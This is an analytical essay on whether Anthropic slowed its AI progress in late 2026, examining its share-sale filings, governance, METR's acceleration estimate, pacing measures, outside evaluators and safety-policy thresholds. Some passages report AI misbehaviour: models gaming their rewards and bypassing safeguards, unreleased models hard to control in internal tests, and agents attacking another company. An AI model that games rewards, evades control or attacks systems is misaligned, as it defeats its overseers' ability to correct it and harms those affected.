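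The natural reply is that Amodei is asking for legislation. Even in September he called on governments to require other companies to admit evaluators, so Karpf was exaggerating when he wrote that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself. By the end of November Amodei was proposing to let the government block a model, even from use inside the company that built it. Karpf, writing ten weeks earlier, could not have known this.

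Karpf had anticipated part of the reply. He argued that Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making rivals adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. That fairly describes the proposals on evaluators, but it fits the waiting period much less well, because Anthropic would have to wait at least four times as long as it does now. Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable under its existing powers. If she is right, the government does not have to wait for a law that Amodei has helped design.

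Calling for democratic control also commits a company to little. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June that OpenAI wanted democratic governments, not companies acting alone, to determine the rules, but three months later Bores accused it of fighting compulsory audits. When lawmakers draft a bill with a 60-day wait, Anthropic's actions will be better evidence of its position than either of Amodei's essays.

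Karpf's position is also in tension with the demand that Anthropic slow down voluntarily, because a voluntary slowdown would require Amodei to use the discretion Karpf wants to take away from him. The two are compatible if the voluntary slowdown is a stopgap. Until a law exists, Amodei and his colleagues decide how fast Anthropic goes, whether or not they should.

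## The view that the share sale sets the pace

Anthropic's founders can choose how fast the company goes, but it owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power and has just sold shares to the public. Some critics think those finances explain its conduct better than Amodei's essays do. A Miami Herald article hinted at this in June, concluding that the safety message and the growth machine "run on the same calendar". That month, Anthropic submitted its draft S-1, scaled up its most powerful model a day later and warned about recursive self-improvement in the same week.

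The timing of Anthropic's warnings is weak evidence on its own, because the company does so much that almost any warning will fall close to some commercial event. The S-1 and its amendments are better evidence because they contain the company's accounts and what it told prospective investors.

### What Anthropic told investors

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that risk factors fill more than 90 pages of the S-1, about a third of the document. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models. It also admitted that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. A company that has to stay at the frontier to succeed will find it hard to slow down alone, even if its chief executive thinks it should.

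Mowshowitz summed up the business plan as "closing the loop", a phrase Anthropic had used in June, in *When AI builds itself*, for a future stage at which AI agents might be able to build and train models themselves. On that reading, Anthropic was asking investors to pay for the process whose speed Amodei later proposed limiting. The plan and the limit are compatible if every company has to obey the limit, because Anthropic could then close the loop slowly without falling behind its competitors.

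Anthropic also described the dangers. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic acknowledged that this concern exists within the company too. It told investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A misaligned model inside Anthropic could therefore undermine the research meant to make later models safe.

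Commentators disagreed about how frank the filing was. Mills called its risk factors the wildest in the history of public offerings. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that it covered the risks to investors at length but included very little about the risks to everyone else.

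They were mostly comparing the filing with different things. It is extraordinary for a prospectus, but its statement that AI "could" pose existential risks is rather mild compared with Amodei's own estimate. According to Nolan, he has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

Chakravorti's complaint points to what is probably the best economic argument for expecting Anthropic to go too fast. Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, but its shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. If going faster raises both profits and the chance of a catastrophe, the shareholders get the profits and other people bear most of the added risk. This would be true of any AI company with limited liability, whether or not it is publicly traded.

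The S-1 also describes political trouble, including a dispute that is hard to explain by commercial motives alone. In February, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to give the government unrestricted lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

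Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide, and could lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have accepted the government's terms. Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it will give up some business on principle, though the principle concerned how customers use its models, not how fast it improves them.

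### What the amendments changed

Anthropic changed the S-1 twice in the fifteen days after making it public.

| Filing | Accounts | Terms of the sale | AI speeding up AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-1, 26 October | First half of 2026 | Blank | Capabilities may advance faster than safety measures |
| Amendment No. 1, 2 November | Third quarter added; computing commitments totalled | Blank | The company "may imminently meet" its threshold |
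| Amendment No. 2, 10 November | Not the main change | 825 million shares at $70 to $78 | The company has determined that it meets the threshold |

According to Rijo, Anthropic filed the first amendment mainly to update its accounts. The amendment left the governance structure unchanged. Its additions on AI research were short but went further than the "may imminently meet" passage that most reporters quoted. According to 杨's account in Chinese, Anthropic told investors that it had previously failed to notice a large increase in its research speed in time, and might do so again. That is an awkward admission from a company that wants the industry to agree on a safe speed, because a company can't keep to a limit without knowing how fast it is moving.

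Hunt reports that Anthropic was also considering changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy to keep humans in control of how it develops frontier models. According to the Chinese reports of another passage, Anthropic had no plans to let Claude build its successors without substantial human oversight. Hunt's account of that passage is weaker, saying that the company did not anticipate being able to do this safely. Anthropic could revise that forecast if its safety research went well. Keeping people in control might also slow research down, but Anthropic could satisfy such a rule and still move very fast.

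METR's finding was not yet public when the first amendment came out, but investors could compare the two by the time of the second amendment. Anyone who read both would have seen that the company and its outside evaluator agreed that progress had become much faster, though not on exactly how much of the change was due to AI.

### How far to trust a prospectus

Lawyers write risk factors to protect the company, which is the obvious objection to quoting them. The company can be held liable for leaving out important facts as well as for making misleading statements, and so can Amodei personally, because a chief executive has to sign the registration statement. Congress gave listed companies some protection for forecasts that turn out wrong, but excluded initial public offerings from it. A company selling shares for the first time therefore has a strong reason to list anything that might go wrong,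 however unlikely.

An AI company would normally warn that it might fall behind its rivals, so Anthropic's warning is not proof that it has decided to race. The warning about imminent acceleration may also be partly defensive, though 杨 notes that sceptics see it as promotion, because a company about to build self-improving AI sounds like a good investment. These motives can conflict, since fear of lawsuits leads a company to include more warnings, while the wish to sell shares leads it to favour warnings that make its product sound powerful.

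The same liability makes other parts of the document more informative. If Anthropic had firmly intended to slow down regardless of its rivals, leaving that out would have been risky, because buyers would have wanted to know. Mowshowitz found that the company instead offered evaluators and left the rest of pacing to the industry. This is strong evidence that in late October it had no settled plan to slow down substantially on its own. It is weaker evidence that the company didn't hope to slow down, since a company that hoped to but hadn't decided anything could have written the same document.

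### What Anthropic was free to say

Securities law also restricts what a company may say outside the prospectus. Before it publicly files its registration statement, a company generally can't offer its shares to the public. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly, so publicity that raises interest in the shares may count even if it doesn't mention them. Lawyers call offering shares too early "gun-jumping". The SEC can respond by delaying the sale, and buyers may be able to demand their money back.

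A company can still announce a planned offering under Rule 135, which allows only a few facts. Anthropic cited this rule in June when it announced its draft S-1 in a few sentences and said that it was not offering to sell anything. Another rule lets a company keep publishing the kind of factual information it regularly gives its customers, but it doesn't cover forecasts.

The restrictions loosen after the public filing. The company may then make spoken offers, as Anthropic did on its roadshow, but most written offers must take the form of a prospectus that meets legal requirements. No one can buy shares until the registration takes effect, as Anthropic warned in its announcement of 26 October and again when it launched the roadshow (Anthropic, 2026). For 25 days after trading begins, dealers must still give buyers a prospectus.

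The best-known accident of this kind happened in 2004, when *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before Google went public. Google responded by adding the interview to its prospectus, which made the company liable for what the founders had said.

These rules might explain some of Anthropic's reticence in the autumn, because a forecast of how quickly Claude would improve could have looked like an attempt to stir up demand for the shares. They may also partly explain why AP got no immediate comment on METR's finding, though the company wasn't silent, since McCandlish wrote about it at length that afternoon. Amodei published his first essay before the S-1 was public and his second 11 days after trading began, when some caution still applied. Calling for the AI industry to improve its products more slowly is unlikely to help sell shares in an AI company, and the rules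 didn't stop him from doing it.

Securities law didn't stop Anthropic from slowing down. It restricts what a company says about its business while it is selling shares, but it doesn't require the company to grow at any particular speed.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic's accounts show why falling behind would be so expensive. The company made an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) collects press reports on the much larger net loss of $80.7 billion. About $72.4 billion of that was an accounting adjustment caused by the company's rising value, not money it had spent.

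Anthropic's revenue could fall quickly. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), an account of the S-1 on a Chinese business site, reports that about 83% of the company's 2025 revenue came from usage-based charges. A customer who prefers a rival's model can move some of its work there without waiting for a contract to end. However, Mills notes that some of Anthropic's agreements for computing power require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain payments could trigger defaults on other agreements.

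If Anthropic had slowed down alone and lost a tenth of its revenue in the first half of the year, it would have lost about $1.6 billion in revenue. With its costs unchanged, its operating loss would have more than tripled, from $0.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic could have cut some costs, but probably not many at short notice.

The long-term commitments make this worse. Rijo describes the $895.4 billion total as spending over the next two decades. That is about $45 billion a year if spread evenly over 20 years, or about $90 billion a year over ten, which may be closer because the big cloud contracts are shorter. In the first half of 2026, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 48% of its revenue, according to 虎嗅网. To keep those costs at 48%, it would need between $93 billion and $187 billion of revenue a year. Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion.

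Anthropic therefore has to grow, but not as fast as it has been growing. Revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third. One more quarter at that rate would take it past the lower figure, and three would take it past the higher one. To meet its commitments, Anthropic has to keep its models about as good as its competitors' so that customers keep choosing Claude, but it doesn't obviously need AI progress at twice its old speed.

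This view explains Anthropic's position quite well without referring to Amodei's beliefs. If Anthropic slowed down alone, it would risk losing customers while its bills stayed the same, but if every company slowed down together, those customers would have nowhere better to go. A company that cared only about money could easily support a joint slowdown and refuse to slow down alone.

### Money as a reason to race, or to stop racing

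Critics who explain Anthropic's conduct by money give two different explanations. In the first, Anthropic has to race because of its investors' money, so the acceleration shows the company's real priorities and Amodei's calls are at best a wish he can't act on. In the second, which Xataka had suggested in September, the costs of racing strain AI companies so badly that a slowdown would come as a relief, and the call to slow down is what shows those priorities.

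| What to look for | If investors' money forces a race | If the call was a plea for financial relief | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Could be high or low | Low | About $131.65 billion |
| New computing contracts | Continue | Slow down or stop | The Google commitment rose by $6.8 billion in the first amendment |
| Start of the acceleration | As pressure from investors grows | No clear prediction | Around October 2025, eight months before the draft S-1 |
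| Slowing down alone | Refuses | Refuses, unless cutting costs is worth losing customers | No plan to do so in the S-1 |

Anthropic's finances look stronger than those of most companies that ask for relief, which weakens the relief story. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised about $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so over its whole history it had spent only about $10 billion more than it took in from customers. Its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive.

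Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. In the passage that Rijo quotes, the company blamed this mainly on $5.0 billion of short-term computing power, which cost much more than it would have under longer contracts, and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Paying a premium for computing power at short notice suggests that Anthropic wanted more of it immediately. A slower race might have saved it some of that premium, so Xataka's suggestion has some basis, but the saving would have been small compared with the company's cash.

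A joint slowdown also wouldn't cancel the minimum payments due under the long-term contracts. If models improved more slowly, customers' spending might grow more slowly too, so a company worried about its bills might well prefer faster progress.

A better version of the relief story is that Anthropic wanted relief from competition, not from costs. Mowshowitz writes that it struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, and its revenue growth fell to 47% from 144% the quarter before. Amodei published his first essay near the end of that quarter. A company that is losing ground might want everyone to pause. But critics have also said that a pause would suit Anthropic because it was ahead. Since the explanation fits equally well whether the company is ahead or behind, it doesn't tell us much about its motives.

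The share sale is unlikely to have caused the acceleration, which began too early, although the racing story fits the accounts better. Commercial pressure may have encouraged Anthropic to use every gain in speed it found, but it doesn't explain the timing of those gains. Better AI tools and training methods explain that more directly.

The sale may matter more for what Anthropic does next. The company didn't need the $81.3 billion to survive. Together with its existing cash, the money would cover roughly a quarter of its long-term commitments, which suggests it was raising the money to expand. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range at $70 to $78 as Roadshow Begins* (2026) reports that the filing also described a separate, conditional private placement of $26 billion. Parekh identifies the buyers as companies in the AI chip supply chain. They earn more when AI developers buy more chips,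 so they have a clear interest in Anthropic continuing to expand quickly.

OpenAI offers a partial comparison. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had all filed for offerings by June, but in late October Parekh mentioned in passing that OpenAI's was "now expected next year". The remark doesn't establish why the date moved or whether OpenAI chose to postpone, so it isn't evidence that the company put safety ahead of money. Still, if an approaching listing made AI companies race, one would expect OpenAI to have felt less pressure that autumn, yet by Mowshowitz's account it had recently been gaining on Anthropic. Competition between the two companies seems a more likely cause of their pace than the stock market, although private investors want returns too.

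### Who could make Anthropic race

Anthropic can answer the claim that shareholders force it to go fast by pointing out that they don't have the votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, held by a company the seven co-founders own, that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Even if every other shareholder voted for a faster pace, the founders could outvote them. Many of Anthropic's business partners hold Class N shares, which ordinarily have no vote.

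Ordinary shareholders can't choose most of Anthropic's board, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust does that. Since Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors must also balance profit against other interests, including its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A board that slowed research to prevent a disaster would therefore have a good defence if shareholders sued over lost profits.

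Together these arrangements make the strong version of this view hard to believe, because investors can't simply order Anthropic to speed up. But shareholders can exert pressure without a vote. Anthropic will probably have to raise more money to meet its commitments, and it will get better terms if its share price is high. It also pays its staff partly in shares and options, so a fall in the price would make it harder to keep them.

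Mowshowitz also reads the governance rules as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, and he expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay. Unlike the trustees, the founders and employees have money at stake. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, although Anthropic says the trustees include AI safety experts. Such a body might insist on honest accounts and sensible management without ever considering whether to delay the next model.

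None of this obliges Anthropic to slow down. The board decides how much weight to give each interest it must balance, and courts are unlikely to interfere if the directors are well informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that a reasonable person could defend. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they need a stake of no more than $2 million, a tiny fraction of Anthropic. A worried investor with that stake could sue, but the people who would suffer from an AI disaster could not unless they also owned enough shares.

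The founders' control is therefore a good defence against the charge that Wall Street runs Anthropic, but it does little to answer the concern that the company is moving too fast. The founders can slow down over shareholders' objections, or keep racing even if shareholders would prefer more caution. If they refuse to slow down, they can cite competition and costs as reasons, but they can't claim that shareholders outvoted them.

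## Whether Anthropic changed course after September

Anthropic's founders have the votes to slow the company down, but there is little evidence that its models were improving more slowly by early December. The company let in outside evaluators within weeks of Amodei's September essay. The steps that could slow its models' improvement came later, mostly in November, and are small compared with a doubling. METR's finding, which many headlines contrasted with the essay, can't show whether Anthropic slowed down after the essay.

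### What 47 days can show

METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress over the previous nineteen months. The team finished work on 29 October 2026, 47 days after Amodei's essay, so roughly seven-eighths of the period it measured came before his appeal.

Even a drastic change in those 47 days would barely have moved the figure. Suppose Anthropic had improved its models at exactly twice the old rate all year and then returned to the old rate on the day the essay appeared. Its average over the year would be

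(318 × 2 + 47 × 1) / 365 ≈ 1.87

times the old rate. If it had stopped improving its models altogether that day, the average would still be about 1.74. Both numbers are well inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR fitted a line to benchmark scores instead of averaging daily rates, so the real effect would differ a bit. It might well be smaller, because Anthropic must have done much of the work on any model it finished in those weeks before the essay appeared.

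The 1.9x figure is therefore consistent with Anthropic having either ignored the essay or followed it completely. It also supports Amodei's premise that AI was speeding up its own development.

In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report. White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in a letter headed *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and that the industry's accelerating progress was the reason for Amodei's appeal. White also mentioned voluntary steps that Anthropic had begun "in recent months", but did not claim that the company had slowed down, although a reply to a parliamentary committee would have been an obvious place to say so.

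METR's overall judgement is better evidence about the weeks after the essay than the 1.9x figure, because it concerned the pace in October and METR was interviewing Anthropic staff and studying internal data until nearly the end of that month. METR saw no clear bottleneck over the next twelve months and a significant risk of further acceleration. If Anthropic had sharply cut its capabilities research after 12 September, METR would probably have noticed, and Anthropic would have had little reason to redact such flattering news. But METR could easily have missed a modest slowdown, since it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x.

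A slowdown may be easier to spot in 2027. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude does. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If Anthropic is pacing itself, it should fall behind that schedule.

### The delay to the next model

The table lists what Anthropic did between the essay and 4 December, apart from releasing models.

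| Step | Made public | What it restricts | Effect on capability growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of at least six weeks to pretraining the next model | 24 November | Training of that model | Slows it |
| Delay to full internal use of a frontier model | 30 November | Use of that model by Anthropic's staff | Slows it, by an unknown amount |
| 14-day wait after training a frontier model | 30 November | Use of that model for capabilities research | Slows it slightly |
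| Outside evaluators inside the company | 18 September to 15 October | Nothing directly | Makes it more visible |
| Scores for how well its models predict text | 4 December | Nothing | Makes it more visible |
| Pause in the general release of new frontier models | 30 November | Customers' access | Neither |
| Repair of more than 18,000 security issues | 30 November | Nothing | Neither |

The delay to pretraining is the most substantial of these. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic moved the start from November to January and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei said the delay had let the company move more people to security and monitoring, and find and fix the 18,000 issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. But fixing them is the kind of work Amodei wanted the industry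 to do with the time it gained, even if it doesn't slow anything down.

A six-week delay has a small effect compared with a doubling of the rate of progress. Even if all progress at Anthropic had stopped for six weeks, a year at twice the old rate would still average about 1.77 times that rate. Some progress also continues, because researchers can go on testing ideas and improving existing models through reinforcement learning, and some of the chips meant for pretraining may be free for experiments. If Tadepalli is right that computing power for research matters nearly as much as researchers' labour, Anthropic could recover part of the lost time by running those experiments.

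It is also unclear how much the essay contributed to the delay. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which brings extra safety requirements under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company may have needed better security by then regardless of what Amodei had written about the industry. He described the delay as proactive and denied that any incident, or credible concern about one, had caused it, which could be true even if the policy also required better security.

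ABC News published a story headed *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) three and a half weeks after its summary had described Anthropic as doubling its speed "despite" Amodei's calls. Neither report is strong evidence about the company's overall pace. The doubling describes a year that was mostly over when Amodei made his appeal, and the delay affects one stage in the making of one model.

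The Straits Times also reports that Anthropic delayed the "full internal deployment" of a frontier model. This drew less attention than the training delay, but it probably targets the process METR studied most directly, because a model can speed up Anthropic's research only if its researchers use it. The effect depends on how long the delay lasted and on what "full" means, since some teams may have had the model throughout.

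Investors took the news calmly. Anthropic's shares had dipped below the offer price of $83 in the week before Amodei's second essay. On the morning it appeared, they were up about 8%, at $98.85, a rise that Parekh connects with the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since shares move for many reasons. But the view that investors force Anthropic to race suggests that shareholders would punish any loss of speed, in which case the shares would probably have fallen.

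### What a 14-day wait costs

Häggström quotes the waiting rule, which covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". Anthropic will wait until 14 days after such a model's training ends before using it for research meant to make later models more capable.

The wording leaves some gaps. If "the frontier" means the industry's frontier rather than Anthropic's own, a model that only catches up with OpenAI's best would be exempt. The 14 days start when training ends, and the quoted text doesn't cover unfinished versions of a model, which a company could use while training continues. Anthropic can also use the new model for safety research from the first day, and some of what it learns will help with capabilities too.

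Even on a strict reading, Anthropic loses much less than 14 days of research per model, because its researchers keep working with the previous one. Suppose the new model made all of Anthropic's research 1.8 times as fast as the old model did. METR's pilot found a gain of that size on one engineering task, but it is surely too high for the company's research as a whole. Two weeks of research with the old model would then take about eight days with the new one (14 / 1.8), so Anthropic would lose about six days. If the new model made research only 1.2 times as fast, it would lose just over two days.

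If Anthropic trains a new frontier model every three months, the wait would slow its progress by between 3% and 7%. Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the second essay, he thought he should have written 85 instead of 50, though he would prefer the driver to stop. The new figure is about right for the waiting period alone, since 85 is a little under 6% slower than 90, but it leaves out the training delay.

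Amodei argues that even a short delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. That is true, and two weeks of examination are better than none. But Anthropic announced the rule only on 30 November, so it can't have affected the company's pace in the eleven weeks after the first essay. It may not matter much for a while, because the model it would most obviously apply to won't begin pretraining until January at the earliest.

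### Releasing models and holding them back

Anthropic continued to release models after the essay. Mowshowitz dates the technical report for Claude Opus 5.5 to around the end of September, about two weeks after Amodei called for slower progress. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. These releases do not contradict the essay, which ruled out a halt to training or technical progress, but they suggest that the company kept to its usual pace for about two months.

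Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Fable 5.2 had come out earlier that month, so the pause was at most a few weeks old.

A pause in releases restricts customers more than researchers, and it could either slow Anthropic's own development or speed it up. Anthropic can keep training a model that it doesn't sell and, once the 14 days are over, use it to build the next one. It might even use the chips that would have served the model to customers for research instead. The pause also prevents criminals from misusing the model and rivals from copying its answers while it is unreleased, though Anthropic gives up revenue in exchange.

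The pause may also hide that pace. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's point that the acceleration is visible only if one counts the companies' unreleased models. If Anthropic doesn't release its best models, its public benchmark scores will level off regardless of its internal progress, and people could easily mistake that for a deliberate slowdown.

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, is the strongest evidence that progress continued inside the company. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than the public ones, and as difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely. Recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers at both companies. At Anthropic, for example, a mathematician working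 with an unreleased research version of Claude had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

Mills cites anonymous sources and doesn't distinguish between the two companies, so it is hard to tell how common these doubts are at Anthropic. Still, the overall account makes it seem unlikely that Anthropic had been slowing its models' improvement since September.

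Some sources thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

An Anthropic spokesperson was blunt about the middle option, telling Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. By that standard, the pause in releases that Amodei described six days later can't be enough by itself. The spokesperson also pointed to the delay in pretraining and said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The word "may" commits Anthropic to very little, and is weaker than the "we must" Amodei used in September, though he was addressing the whole industry.

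### Letting outsiders look

Anthropic moved much faster on evaluators, the one step to which Amodei had committed Anthropic alone. On 18 September, six days after the essay, it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the work as testing models and their safeguards and assessing the models' alignment, led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation.

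Anthropic admitted that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. There was also no settled way to pay them. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic would itself pay Accenture, although the company thought pooled or government funding would be better.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, the startup that OpenAI's agents had attacked.

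In the same update, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR, which takes no money from AI companies, meets that standard more easily than Accenture does. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits to some degree when those businesses trust the models.

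The French technology site Clubic reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) that METR had sent six evaluators to Anthropic, who could publish their conclusions without a veto from the company. This arrangement is separate from the study that produced the 1.9x figure, though the two overlapped for the last two weeks of October.

Evaluators also make the other steps easier to check. Nobody outside Anthropic can see whether a researcher uses a new model on the tenth day of a 14-day wait, but an evaluator who works alongside the staff and can question them has a much better chance of finding out. An evaluator would also be better placed to check the claim that people have moved to security work. Outsiders can't currently check that claim, particularly as Anthropic had dropped METR's planned review of how it divides computing power between safety and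 capabilities.

This is also the step that spread furthest. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Amodei cites the accord as support for his approach, but working with outsiders could mean much less than giving them an employee's access.

### A yardstick for pacing

Companies would need to agree on how to measure speed before they could agree on a speed limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Mills reports that Altman called the proposal "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". On 4 December Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in the post *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

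To calculate perplexity, one gives a model a text and records the probability it assigned to each word (strictly, each token) that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and one that gave it one in five would have a perplexity of 5. A lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit on capabilities would forbid models with a perplexity below some value until their developer had shown adequate safeguards.

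Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but thought that perplexity missed much of what makes models capable and was easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Pretraining lowers perplexity directly because it teaches a model to predict text, whereas reinforcement learning teaches it to succeed at tasks and can make it much more capable without making it any better at prediction. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning.

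That would be unfortunate if Mills's sources are right about the dangers. They said reinforcement learning is one of the methods that widen the gap between what models can do and how well people can control them, because models learn to game their rewards and may bypass safeguards when cheating earns a higher score.

Kaplan's objections seem sound, but the obvious alternative, AECI, has problems too. This index, which is behind METR's estimate, does reflect gains from reinforcement learning, but Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on more and more of its tests. Anthropic also calculates the index itself, partly from internal benchmarks that its rivals would have to accept without checking.

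## Whether Anthropic told the public how fast it was moving

An agreement on pacing would work only if companies reported their speed honestly. Anthropic told the public several times in 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, so it didn't hide the acceleration. But the speed-up it described in August sounded smaller than the one in its private report. The private figure was just under a threshold in the company's safety policy, and outsiders learned this only twelve weeks later.

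### What the threshold counts

Anthropic can meet the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy in two ways. One, according to Zinner, is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In November Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to that. The other is to double the pace of progress, which the policy defines as making two years' worth of progress, at the baseline rate, in one year.

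Anthropic compares its pace with both the progress it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. The rule applies if Anthropic can "observe or expect" these conditions, so a forecast can be enough.

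The two baselines can give different answers. METR's central guesses are that Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace in October and would have moved at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. It was therefore moving about 1.7 times as fast as it would have without AI (2 / 1.2), a little short of the threshold if both comparisons have to show a doubling. But Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the threshold.

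The policy also warns that doubling the pace "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. In a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli also used, labour has an exponent of 0.55. With computing power fixed, researchers would therefore have to become about 3.5 times as productive (2^(1/0.55)) to double the pace. Anthropic's staff could honestly report working twice as fast while the company was well below the threshold.

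Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met the threshold, using data it collects. It can also change the threshold, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated one for automated AI research among the policy changes since the previous report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report. It had not requested one for the August report when Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, recommended that it do so next time.

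### What crossing it triggers

Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to reach what the policy calls an "eyes on everything" state. It would record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. Anthropic plans this because people may lose track of what is happening as Claude does more of the research.

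Zinner says Anthropic also plans to carry out ambitious security research and systematically assess its models' alignment, partly by studying their internal workings. It would try to make its own testers better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. Its Risk Reports would describe its progress on this work, and outsiders would review the reports.

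None of these plans requires slower research. The policy also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Amodei made the same distinction in his essays between precautions the company takes alone and restraint it wants from everyone.

Anthropic had some reason to stay below the threshold in August, since crossing it meant expensive work and closer scrutiny. But crossing it did not require a pause, which would have been a stronger reason, and news of a doubling might even have pleased prospective investors.

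### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic published the Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. In the public version, it acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported this to investors the same day, along with Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its production software.

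Brinsa says Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this figure was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

In its November review, METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x. A year at that pace yields as much progress as 23.6 months at the old one, about eleven days short of a doubling. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely, so it made little sense to stress that the figure was below two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and judged that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

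Anthropic can reasonably say in its defence that it published its best guess, which was below 2. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. Anthropic was also fairly open about causes in the public version. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the speed-up of 2025, but it called its models "a key factor in the faster trends" since then. METR reached much the same view in November.

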